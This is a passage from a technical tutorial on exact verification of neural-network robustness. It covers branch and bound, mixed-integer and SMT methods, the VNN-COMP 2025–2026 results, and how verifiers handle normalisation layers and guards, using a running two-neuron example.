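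A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, far too many to list. Exact verification searches through these patterns, and a practical method has to rule out most of them without checking each one individually.

### Why the worst case is hard

Searching for a counterexample means deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The on/off pattern of a counterexample is such evidence, because linear programming can check it quickly. "Complete" means that every other problem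 in NP can be translated into this one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

To prove completeness, it is enough to translate one problem that is already known to be NP-complete. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "a or not b or c". A ReLU network can evaluate such a formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true, and each clause becomes one hidden neuron. For the clause above, the neuron is

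ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

When every input is 0 or 1, each clause neuron outputs 1 if all three parts of its clause are false and 0 if at least one is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons' outputs, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

Inputs such as 0.5 stand for neither true nor false, and the query has to exclude them. For each variable, two more neurons compute

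ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5)

which is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values over all variables. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that answered every query of this kind quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs and a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, so the problem is hard even with one hidden layer. Kaulen and colleagues report the same dimensions for SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark that Edoardo Manino built from random 3-SAT formulas. He chose 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answer to each query is known in advance.

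Asking whether a network is stable is the opposite of asking whether a counterexample exists. A single input can refute stability, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of it, so a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof.

### Why many small instances are easy

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and an individual query can be much easier. Only unstable neurons need separate cases, so a network with k of them has at most 2ᵏ patterns, however many stable neurons it has. In the two-neuron network, k is 0 up to ε = 0.5, so checking a single linear function is enough to answer the query. But in the 3-SAT network, each input ranges from 0 to 1, so every clause neuron is unstable.

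Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. Li and Nguyen used it to make a competition benchmark that includes both original and rewritten versions of ACAS Xu networks and some image classifiers. In the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues report, the strongest verifier solved 171 of the 220 queries and the next best solved 77.

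The number of inputs also limits the number of cases. A first-layer neuron switches between on and off where z = 0, which is a line if the network has two inputs. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, although 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ conceivable on/off patterns. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, 50 first-layer neurons produce at most about 2.4 million regions. Later layers divide these further, but with a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. This limit doesn't apply to the 3-SAT networks because every extra variable adds an input.

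The results on another benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, fit this explanation. Its networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues tested solved all 32 queries.

A query is also easier when the lowest margin is well above 0, because even a loose bound can then prove most regions without dividing them. Queries are hard when ε is close to the true radius.

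### Mixed-integer programming

An optimisation solver can handle the cases if each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ uδ

h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

δ in {0, 1}

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining constraint repeats a known limit on z. The affine layers and an ℓ∞ ball are already linear, so minimising the margin becomes a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

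The solver usually begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the third and fourth constraints then gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle relaxation. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.7, the first bound is therefore the same as the triangle's, −0.043, and the second neuron has δ ≈ 0.64. The solver then solves the problem separately with that neuron's δ fixed at 0 and at 1. The minimum is 2.1 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so the lowest margin is exactly 0.1.

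Tight limits l and u can show that a neuron is stable (l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0), in which case it needs no δ. For the neurons that remain unstable, tighter limits bring the first bound closer to the exact answer. If the limits on z1 and z2 were −100 and 100, the first bound at ε = 0.7 would be −49.2 instead of −0.043. The final answer would be the same, but in a larger network such a loose first bound leaves far more cases to explore.

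Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake made this encoding practical in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first posted in 2017. Their program, MIPVerify, first computes interval limits, which take little computation, and then solves linear programs only for the neurons that the intervals leave undecided. Bosman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that commercial solvers can settle many instances in reasonable time even though mixed-integer programming is NP-hard. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, still uses the approach for smaller networks, with limits computed by α-CROWN.

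### Lazy splitting in SMT solvers

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine reasoning about cases with a method for a particular kind of constraint, here linear inequalities. To delay splitting, the SMT solver Reluplex and its successor Marabou treat a neuron's input z and output y as separate variables and at first ignore the rule y = ReLU(z). They use the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If there are none, no counterexample exists. If there are, but some neuron's y does not equal ReLU(z), the solver changes one of the two and uses simplex to adjust the other variables. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs to that neuron keep failing.

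At ε = 0.7, a search for an input with m ≤ 0 could begin at (0.7, −0.7), where the triangle relaxation allows a negative margin. Repairing the second neuron's output raises m to 0.1, so the search has to move elsewhere. The square contains no counterexample, so such repairs can't succeed, and the solver eventually splits this neuron and finds both cases infeasible. When a counterexample does exist, the repairs may reach it without any split.

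NeuralSAT adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of on/off choices is impossible, the solver records the smallest part it can find that causes the conflict. It then skips every later case that contains that part.

### Branch and bound

In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound combined with fast linear bounds on graphics processors. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole ball, and repeats these steps:

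1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin, for example with CROWN. If the bound is positive, the case is proved and needs no further work.
2. Otherwise, try some inputs from the case. If one has a margin of 0 or less, return it as a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the case, split it in two and add both parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds for the whole ball. The method saves time by closing cases, since one positive bound can cover an enormous number of on/off patterns. A graphics processor can also bound thousands of cases at once.

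For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.7, one split on z2 is enough. If z2 ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs z2. The first ReLU outputs at least z1, so

m ≥ z1 − z2 + 1.5 = 2·x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0.1

If z2 ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and m ≥ 1.5. The first neuron is still unstable, but the verifier doesn't have to split it.

The choice of which neuron to split can greatly affect the number of cases, and so the length of the search, but it never makes the answer wrong. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes several ways to choose. The verifier BaBSB computes quick bounds for the possible splits and picks the split that gives the tightest bounds. VeriNet chooses by estimating how strongly each neuron influences the bounds on the output.

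### Using the split in the bound

The split on z2 worked because fixing that neuron removed the looseness. Often the verifier must also account for each case covering only part of the ball. If it splits z1 first, then in the case z1 ≤ 0 the first ReLU outputs 0, and the second neuron is on because z2 = 2·x1 − z1 ≥ 0.6. The margin is therefore 1.5 − z2. The minimum of this expression over the whole ball is −0.9, at (1.7, −0.7), but z1 = 1 there, so that point is outside the case.

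β-CROWN brings the missing condition into the linear bound. Since z1 ≤ 0, adding β·z1 with any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression:

m ≥ 1.5 − z2 + β·z1 = 1.5 + (β − 1)·x1 + (β + 1)·x2

With β = 0, the bound's lowest value over the square is −0.9. With β = 1, x1 cancels and the bound is 2·x2 + 1.5, which is at least 0.1 over the square. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so gradient steps can optimise β together with the slopes α. This is why the method is called α,β-CROWN. The calculation consists mostly of matrix products and needs no linear programming solver.

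In the other half, z1 ≥ 0, the best β raises the bound only from −0.1 to −0.043. This is still negative, so the verifier must also split z2. That makes three cases, instead of the two it needed when it split z2 first.

Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron, the best β gives the exact minimum for the case, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, some derived from cases it has already ruled out.

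A smooth activation function such as tanh has no on and off pieces, so GenBaB, another component of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to these functions by splitting the range of a neuron's input. If a tanh neuron's input lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the two parts could be 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.5. Each part has a tighter relaxation than the full range, but the relaxation is never exact, so the search can go on indefinitely if the lowest margin is exactly 0.

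### Splitting the input

The verifier can also divide the ball itself. At ε = 0.7, cutting the square at x2 = 0 is enough to prove that m > 0. In the lower half, z2 is always positive, so m ≥ 2·x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0.1. In the upper half, z1 is always positive, and CROWN gives a lower bound of about 1.23. Cutting at x1 = 1 is less effective. The right half is verified with a lower bound of 0.1, but CROWN's usual slope gives a lower bound of −0.033 in the left half.

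Input splitting works with any architecture whose output the verifier can bound, and it suits networks with few inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28-by-28-pixel digit image. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

Cuts parallel to the axes can miss the place where a neuron changes state. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes

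ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

for x and y between 0 and 1. The result is the larger of the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. A linear relaxation proves only that it is at most 1.5. Suppose a verifier halves the range of x again and again and follows the part next to x = 1. The second neuron remains unstable in that part, and after ten halvings the upper bound is still about 1.001. The output really does reach 1, so there is no slack to absorb even a tiny error. (A claim of "at most 1.01" would need only finitely many cuts.)

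One diagonal cut along y = x solves the problem. On one side the output is y, on the other it is x, and neither exceeds 1. Hjort and Rezine automated such cuts in a program called DCut. It cuts the input space where a linear bound on an unstable neuron equals 0. It then rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, uses small linear programs to find the range of each new coordinate, and recomputes the bounds. If a neuron in a deeper layer has different lower and upper linear bounds, DCut makes up to three parts, in which the neuron is on, off or still undecided.

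On ACAS Xu, DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that cuts parallel to the axes, in 93.53 per cent of the queries. In one query it analysed 64 and ReluVal analysed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 per cent of the queries, because solving the linear programs takes time. It also uses a different relaxation from ReluVal's, so the cuts may not account for the whole reduction. The comparison includes none of the tools that now lead the competition. The experiment is good evidence that DCut's diagonal cuts reduce the number of cases, but not that they save time.

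### Discarding what is already proved

A negative bound for a case can still prove the property for part of it. At ε = 0.7, CROWN gives

m ≥ (1/7)·x1 + (13/7)·x2 + 1.157

and the property holds wherever the right-hand side is positive. The remaining inputs fit into a box with x1 between 0.3 and 1 and x2 between −0.7 and about −0.646, less than 2 per cent of the square. In this box z2 is always positive, so m ≥ 2·x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0.1 and the proof is finished without a single split.

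Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team introduced in 2025, uses this idea in input and neuron splitting. It discards the parts of a case that linear bounds have already proved and tightens the limits on hidden neurons in the rest. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team claims the method cut problem size and running time by more than 50 per cent each when verifying Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller is stable.

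Published results that Wizwand has collected suggest that the saving varies. *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, which covers a benchmark of Lyapunov functions, lists 142 million subproblems and 115 seconds for α,β-CROWN, against 5.3 million and 84 seconds with the most thorough form of clipping. In *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, the same form halves the number of subproblems but raises the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A form that needs less computation lowers the time to 1,166 seconds. These figures are second-hand, but they agree with DCut's results in that a verifier can visit fewer cases and still take longer.

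### Finding the largest provable radius

The two-case proof for the running example does not depend on ε being 0.7. For any ε, the margin is at least 1.5 − 2ε if z2 ≥ 0 and at least 1.5 otherwise, so the prediction is stable for every ε below 0.75. At (1, −0.75) the hidden neurons receive 0.25 and 1.75, and

m = 0.25 − 1.75 + 1.5 = 0

This point lies at distance 0.75, so the true radius is exactly 0.75. CROWN with the best slope certified 0.683, and interval propagation certified 0.375.

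For larger networks nobody can read the radius off a formula, but a verifier that answers queries at a fixed ε can find it by bisection. This works because a proof at one ε also covers every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε also refutes every larger one. Starting between 0 and 1, the search for the two-neuron network would run as follows:

- ε = 0.5 is proved, so the radius is at least 0.5.
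- ε = 0.75 has a counterexample, so the radius is at most 0.75.
- ε = 0.625 and ε = 0.6875 are both proved, which leaves an interval of 0.0625.

Each query halves the interval, and ten queries reduce it to less than 0.001. A counterexample can shorten the search, because its distance from the reference input is an upper bound on the radius and may be well below the query's ε.

Queries near the true radius tend to be the slowest, so the search often ends with a gap between the largest ε it has proved and the smallest it has refuted. Only the proved value is a certificate. To handle slow queries, Bosman and colleagues run several values of ε in parallel and cancel those that another answer makes redundant. Some verifiers, including MIPVerify and a variant of Marabou called MarabouOpt, minimise the distance to a counterexample directly, whereas bisection works with any verifier.

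### The 2025 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual contest between verifiers, run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor. The time limits for a benchmark's queries may total at most six hours, and finishing a query early earns no extra points. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply a valid one. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,000. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

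The table shows the 2025 results for six tools on four benchmarks of small networks. Each result is the total number of correct proofs and counterexamples, and the last column gives the overall score out of 1,600 across the 16 regular benchmarks.

| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | safeNLP (1,080) | SAT ReLU (100) | cersyve (12) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 1,080 | 100 | 12 | 1,566.9 |
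| NeuralSAT | 186 | 1,070 | 100 | 10 | 1,430.2 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 978 | 59 | 8 | 1,228.4 |
| CORA | 183 | 982 | 100 | 11 | 987.2 |
| NNV | 110 | 348 | 18 | 3 | 796.4 |
| nnenum | 186 | 976 | 44 | did not enter | 740.3 |

A seventh tool, the sampling-based SobolBox, came last with 593.3 and gave 33 wrong answers on SAT ReLU. CORA gave one wrong answer on safeNLP and one on cersyve, where the 150-point penalty exceeded the 110 points it had earned.

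According to Kaulen and colleagues, the ACAS Xu queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools each solved all 186 in at most 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Part of the progress comes from better hardware and from the years developers have had to tune their tools to these queries.

A benchmark with smaller networks can be harder to verify. A safeNLP network has about a third as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network and only one hidden layer, yet nnenum solved every ACAS Xu query and left 104 safeNLP queries unsolved. Much of the difference is probably because safeNLP has 30 inputs instead of five and allows only 20 seconds per query. Proofs can also be harder than counterexamples, since a proof must rule out a violation in every case, while a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds.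 On SAT ReLU, PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed proofs for only 9 of the 50 formulas that have no solution.

The cersyve networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. They are safety certificates for controllers, and their properties must hold over the entire range of states rather than in a small ball around one input. α,β-CROWN proved all six properties that hold, NeuralSAT proved four, and PyRAT proved two. Even a small network can therefore be hard to verify if ε is large.

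### The 2026 competition

The seventh competition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, was much larger, with 13 tools from 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 queries. The four benchmarks in the table returned with the same number of queries. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN in first place again, followed in order by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple, ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate.

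The organisers also stopped letting a counterexample overturn another tool's proof if it breaks the property only when the output is allowed a tolerance of 0.0001. Such a counterexample still earns full points.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. It combines most of the methods described so far: linear bounds with optimised slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its second place suggests that a newcomer can now quickly combine these techniques into a competitive tool. A later section discusses whether anyone should trust a verifier's code.

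SuperSimple is a baseline that does no splitting. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and otherwise returns "unknown". It still finished ninth, ahead of nnenum, which does split. The ranking reflects coverage more than strength, because SuperSimple entered every benchmark and nnenum entered only 12. For verifying a network like ACAS Xu, the results on that benchmark, where nnenum was perfect in 2025, are a better guide than the overall ranking.

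Trying more than one verifier can also help. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each and ε = 0.012. For digit classifiers with ReLU and no pooling layers, at least one of five verifiers that ran without graphics processors solved 1,913 of 2,500 queries, but only 42 were solved by all five. One strong verifier and four weak ones could produce the same numbers, so König also measured how much each verifier added to the others. The top performers complemented each other, and none was consistently ahead.

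## Normalisation and other branching operations

The methods described so far apply to networks made of affine layers and activation functions of one variable. Many networks also divide their intermediate values by another quantity or choose between two computations. Batch normalisation adds no work for the verifier, because its divisor is constant during verification. Layer normalisation makes verification harder because its divisor changes with the input. Dividing by the largest coordinate also uses a divisor that changes with the input, and it adds a case for every coordinate that could be the largest. An "if" statement can make the output jump, and then the proof has to cover both branches.

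### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation rescales each neuron's value by the mean and standard deviation of that value over a group of examples. After training, fixed averages take their place. For a neuron with value z, the run-time operation is

y = γ(z − μ)/√(v + c) + β

where μ and v are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are trained numbers, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. None of these depends on the input, so the operation is affine. If the preceding layer computes z = w·x + b, then with s = γ/√(v + c)

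y = (s·w)·x + s(b − μ) + β

A program can therefore delete the normalisation and store s·w as the new weights and s(b − μ) + β as the new bias. For example, suppose batch normalisation with μ = 1, v = 4, γ = 3 and β = 0.5 follows the neuron z1 = x1 + x2. If we ignore c, s is 1.5 and the two steps together compute 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1. If a ReLU separates the affine layer from the normalisation, the program can fold the normalisation into the next affine layer instead.

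The resulting certificate applies only to the run-time form. If the deployed software leaves batch normalisation in training mode, the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, so the software computes a different function from the one that was verified.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation works on the entries of a single vector, such as the outputs of one layer. For a vector x with d entries, mean μ and variance v, it computes

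yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ, where σ = √(v + c)

Here μ and v change with every input. Subtracting the mean and applying γᵢ and βᵢ are affine operations. The difficulty comes entirely from dividing xᵢ − μ by σ, because both depend on the same entries.

A vector with two entries is enough to show this. Write the entries as p + y and p − y, so that y is half their difference. Their mean is p and their variance is y². With γ = 1 and β = 0, the first normalised entry is

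y/√(y² + c)

and the second is its negative. A typical value of c is 0.00001. If y can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the denominator lies between 0.00316 and 0.10005. A verifier that stores separate intervals for the numerator and the denominator has to allow for 0.1 divided by 0.00316, so its limits on the output are ±31.6. But the denominator is small only when the numerator is small too, and the output never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

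Separate intervals are also too wide when the two entries are far apart. For y between 0.4 and 0.6, they give a range of 0.67 to 1.5, while the true output varies only from 0.99997 to 0.99999.

A better bound cannot remove a further problem near y = 0. The function's slope there is 1/√c, or about 316, so the output rises from −0.95 at y = −0.01 to 0.95 at y = 0.01. The entries 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.95 and −0.95, and changing each entry by 0.02 so that they swap places also swaps the outputs. The operation acts almost like a branch on which entry is larger. If the ball contains inputs where the two entries are equal, later layers can receive almost any value between −1 and 1, and the true radius may be small. With three or more entries, the output also varies away from such ties, and normalisation can stretch a small change by a factor of up to 1/σ.

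Branch and bound can recover the precision that separate intervals lose, but only slowly. Splitting at y = 0 does not help at first, because the upper limit for y between 0 and 0.1 is still 31.6. Each further halving of the part next to 0 halves its limit, so five more splits are needed to bring it below 1. The other parts also need splitting, since the upper limit for y between 0.05 and 0.1, for example, is still about 2.

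Shi and colleagues bound normalisation with linear functions in several steps: the square of each xᵢ − μ, the sum of the squares, the square root, the reciprocal, and the product of that reciprocal with the numerator. They use a reciprocal and a product because a quotient is harder to bound directly. Checking the four corners of a rectangle is enough to show that a plane lies below a product everywhere in it, but a quotient can come closest to the plane at an interior point. The bounds first become loose at the squares, because the linear lower bound on the square of xᵢ − μ is exactly 0 when xᵢ − μ can have either sign. If this happens to many entries, the lower limit on σ becomes small and the upper limit on the quotient becomes large.

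### A limit that holds for every input

Two facts about the normalised entries zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ keep these limits under control. The zᵢ add up to 0, and their squares add up to d·v/(v + c), which is at most d. Take any one entry, z_k. The other d − 1 entries add up to −z_k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of d − 1 numbers is at most d − 1 times the sum of their squares, so

z_k² ≤ (d − 1)(d − z_k²)

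Collecting the z_k² terms gives d·z_k² ≤ d(d − 1), and therefore

|z_k| ≤ √(d − 1)

For two entries the limit is 1, as in the example. When c is 0, no smaller limit is valid for all vectors. For instance, the entries 3, −1, −1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 3, so the first becomes √3, which is the limit for four entries. After the final scaling and shift, the output lies within |γ_k|√(d − 1) of β_k. RMS normalisation, a variant that divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean, satisfies only the condition on the squares, so its limit is √d.

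Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this limit in a verifier for transformers, the architecture behind language models. The verifier works with an extended kind of zonotope in which noise symbols can be multiplied together. To measure the effect of the limit, they computed the average width of the output bounds for a small transformer with two layers, using three inputs:

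| Bounds | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the limit | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| With the limit | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

At ε = 0.01 the limit makes no difference, because the bounds are already tighter. At ε = 0.1 it stops them from growing out of control. It also prevents errors from accumulating over many layers, because every layer normalisation brings the bounds back within the same limit. However, the limit holds for every possible input, so it gives no information about a particular ball. It can keep a calculation usable, but proving stability still requires tighter bounds.

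### Dividing by the largest coordinate

A simpler kind of normalisation divides a vector by its largest absolute entry:

n(x) = max(|x1|, …, |xd|)

This divisor is piecewise linear, and a network can compute it with ReLUs, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Wherever the i-th entry has the largest absolute value, n(x) is xᵢ or −xᵢ. Each entry that can have the largest absolute value therefore adds one case, or two if it can have either sign there.

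Limits on the entries often rule out most of the cases. Suppose four absolute values lie in the ranges [0.8, 1.2], [0.1, 0.5], [0.9, 1.0] and [0, 0.7]. Only the first and third can be the largest, because the third is at least 0.9 and the second and fourth never exceed 0.7. Max pooling, a layer in many image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, creates cases in the same way but involves no division.

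Now put this normalisation in front of the two-neuron network, so that the network receives x/n(x) instead of x. At the reference input (1, 0), n is 1 and the margin is still 1.5. As long as ε is below 0.5, x1 is always the largest entry, so n(x) = x1 and the network receives (1, x2/x1). Both hidden neurons receive positive values while |x2| < x1, so the margin is

m = 2·x2/x1 + 1.5

With normalisation, the margin reaches 0 when x2 = −0.75·x1. The nearest such point to (1, 0) in the ℓ∞ norm is (4/7, −3/7), at distance 3/7, so normalisation reduces the true radius from 0.75 to about 0.429. Lowering x1 did not affect the original margin near the reference input, but now it makes the ratio x2/x1 more negative.

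Separate intervals certify much less. They treat n as a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε with no connection to x1, so the first normalised entry appears to range from (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) to (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), although it is always exactly 1. Carrying these intervals through the network gives

m ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) − (1 + 3ε)/(1 − ε) + 1.5

which reaches 0 at about ε = 0.221. No entry of a normalised vector can exceed 1 in absolute value, and capping the intervals at 1 raises the certified radius to 1/3. If the verifier also recognises that x1 is always the largest entry, it can set the first normalised entry to exactly 1. Interval propagation through the rest of the network then gives m ≥ 1.5 − 2ε/(1 − ε), which certifies the whole true radius of 3/7.

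### Clearing the denominator

A stability proof needs only the sign of the margin, and multiplying the margin by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged. For a ReLU network, this can remove the division altogether. The method relies on the fact that for any positive n,

n·ReLU(z) = ReLU(n·z)

Let the first hidden layer receive x/n(x) and compute h = ReLU(W·x/n(x) + b). Multiplying by n(x) gives

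n(x)·h = ReLU(W·x + n(x)·b)

The weights now act on x itself, and only the bias has changed. The next layer receives h, so multiplying its output by n(x) again replaces h with n(x)·h and multiplies the bias by n(x). Repeating this up to the last layer shows that

n(x)·f(x/n(x)) = the same network applied to x, with every bias multiplied by n(x)

The only bias in the two-neuron network is the 1.5 in the margin. The verifier therefore has to prove that

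ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1.5·max(|x1|, |x2|) > 0

This is an ordinary ReLU network, so every method from the earlier sections applies. For ε below 0.5 it reduces to 2·x2 + 1.5·x1, whose minimum over the square is 1.5 − 3.5ε. Linear bounds find this minimum exactly. Interval propagation still treats the terms as independent and gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 5.5ε.

| Method | Certified radius |
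|---|---|
| Separate intervals for x1, x2 and n | 0.221 |
| The same, with normalised entries capped at 1 | 0.333 |
| Intervals, using the fact that x1 is the largest | 0.429 |
| Cleared denominator, intervals | 0.273 |
| Cleared denominator, linear bounds | 0.429 |
| True radius | 0.429 |

The same step works for layer normalisation. Its divisor σ is not piecewise linear, but it is a convex function of the entries, so any tangent lies below it. Suppose that a margin equals 1.2 − y/√(y² + c), where the fraction is the normalised entry from the earlier example. The fraction never exceeds 1, so the margin is always at least 0.2. For y between −0.1 and 0.1, separate intervals give a lower bound of 1.2 − 31.6 = −30.4. Clearing the denominator turns the claim into

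1.2·√(y² + c) − y > 0

The tangent to the square root at y = 0.00477 has slope 1/1.2. Replacing the root with this tangent cancels y and leaves a constant, about 0.0021, so this single tangent proves the property for every y, even outside the interval.

Clearing the denominator has three main requirements:

- The divisor must be positive throughout the ball. For layer normalisation c guarantees this, but for n(x) the ball must not contain the zero vector.
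- The activation function must scale in the way that ReLU does. Leaky ReLU and max pooling also qualify, but tanh and the sigmoid do not.
- Every path from the input to the output must pass through the normalisation. Transformers usually add a block's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the division. Multiplying that part by n(x) creates a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, which is also hard to bound.

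Several normalisations in a row need not complicate verification. Multiplying a vector by a positive number before dividing it by its largest absolute entry does not change the result. A second normalisation therefore cancels the factor n(x) left over from the first, and the verifier can clear the second denominator in the same way. The margin of such a network is a ratio, but multiplying it by the last positive divisor gives a piecewise linear function with the same sign.

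When the denominator cannot be cleared, some exact solvers can handle the division as a constraint, q·σ = xᵢ − μ, where q is a new variable for the quotient. This constraint is quadratic, so a solver for linear constraints is not enough, and the search still depends on tight bounds for q. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, used a solver of this kind on small transformers. They encoded other divisions as quadratic constraints but removed the one in layer normalisation, because dividing by a small σ makes the bounds on the variables too wide.

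### Guards and switches

Programmers often protect a division with a guard, such as "divide by n(x) only if n(x) exceeds 0.8, and otherwise leave x unchanged". This avoids dividing by a number close to 0, but it makes the function discontinuous, because the network's input jumps from x to x/0.8 as n(x) rises past 0.8.

If n(x) stays on one side of the threshold throughout the ball, the guard has no effect on the proof, just as a stable ReLU needs no split. Otherwise the verifier divides the ball at the threshold and proves the property once for each branch. In the two-neuron example with the guard at 0.8 and ε = 0.5, the two cases are:

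- For x1 up to 0.8, the network receives x unchanged. The margin is 2·x2 + 1.5, which is at least 0.5.
- For x1 from 0.8 upwards, the network receives x/x1. The margin is 2·x2/x1 + 1.5, which is at least 1.5 − 1/0.8 = 0.25.

Both bounds are positive, so the prediction is stable. Both cases include the threshold itself because linear programming cannot express a strict inequality, which can make the proof harder but not wrong. The guard also increases the true radius from 0.429 to 0.6 by preventing division by small numbers.

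The margin is still discontinuous at (0.8, −0.5), where one branch gives 0.5 and the other gives 0.25. Both values are positive in this network, but in another the jump could take the margin below 0, and two almost identical inputs on either side of the threshold would then receive different predictions. A gradient search can easily miss such a counterexample, because the gradient within one branch contains no information about the other.

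A designer can avoid the jump by always dividing by the larger of n(x) and 0.8, which makes the function continuous. In the example, the true radius is still 0.6, and the verifier can clear the denominator as before, with max(n(x), 0.8) in place of n(x). The constant c in layer normalisation has a similar effect, since it keeps σ from falling below √c. A larger c makes the function less steep. With c = 0.01, the slope in the two-entry example is at most 10 instead of 316. But the network has to be trained with the larger c, since changing c afterwards changes what the network computes.

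Some networks are discontinuous by design. The traffic-sign benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses binarised networks, in which most weights are −1 or 1 and a sign function turns a neuron's value into −1 or 1. In the largest of its three networks, which recognises German signs with 96.45 per cent accuracy, all but 2,368 of the 1,775,264 parameters are binary. Batch normalisation adds no difficulty here either. If it computes s·z + t with s > 0 just before a sign function, the result is non-negative exactly when z ≥ −t/s, so the two operations together act as a single threshold on z.

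Some systems switch between whole networks. ACAS Xu, for example, selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. If these two values are known, a proof for the selected network is enough. If uncertainty about the time extends into the next interval, the proof must also cover the neighbouring network.

The choice of branch can also depend on another network's output. A learned index, one of the applications in the competition benchmark NN4Sys, predicts where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which network makes the second. According to the benchmark designers, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues, verification tools support such a switch poorly or not at all. The designers therefore trained one larger network to do the whole task.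 Any verifier can read this network, but a proof about it does not cover the tree it replaced. To verify the tree itself, one would have to extend the argument used for a guard to more branches, proving the property for each second-stage network on all the inputs that the first stage could send to it.

### Removing the division from transformers

In 2020, Shi and colleagues measured how much layer normalisation reduces the certified radius. They trained small transformers to classify reviews as positive or negative, with each word represented by a vector called its embedding. They then perturbed one word's embedding at a time and searched for the certified radius, the largest radius at which their method could prove the prediction stable.

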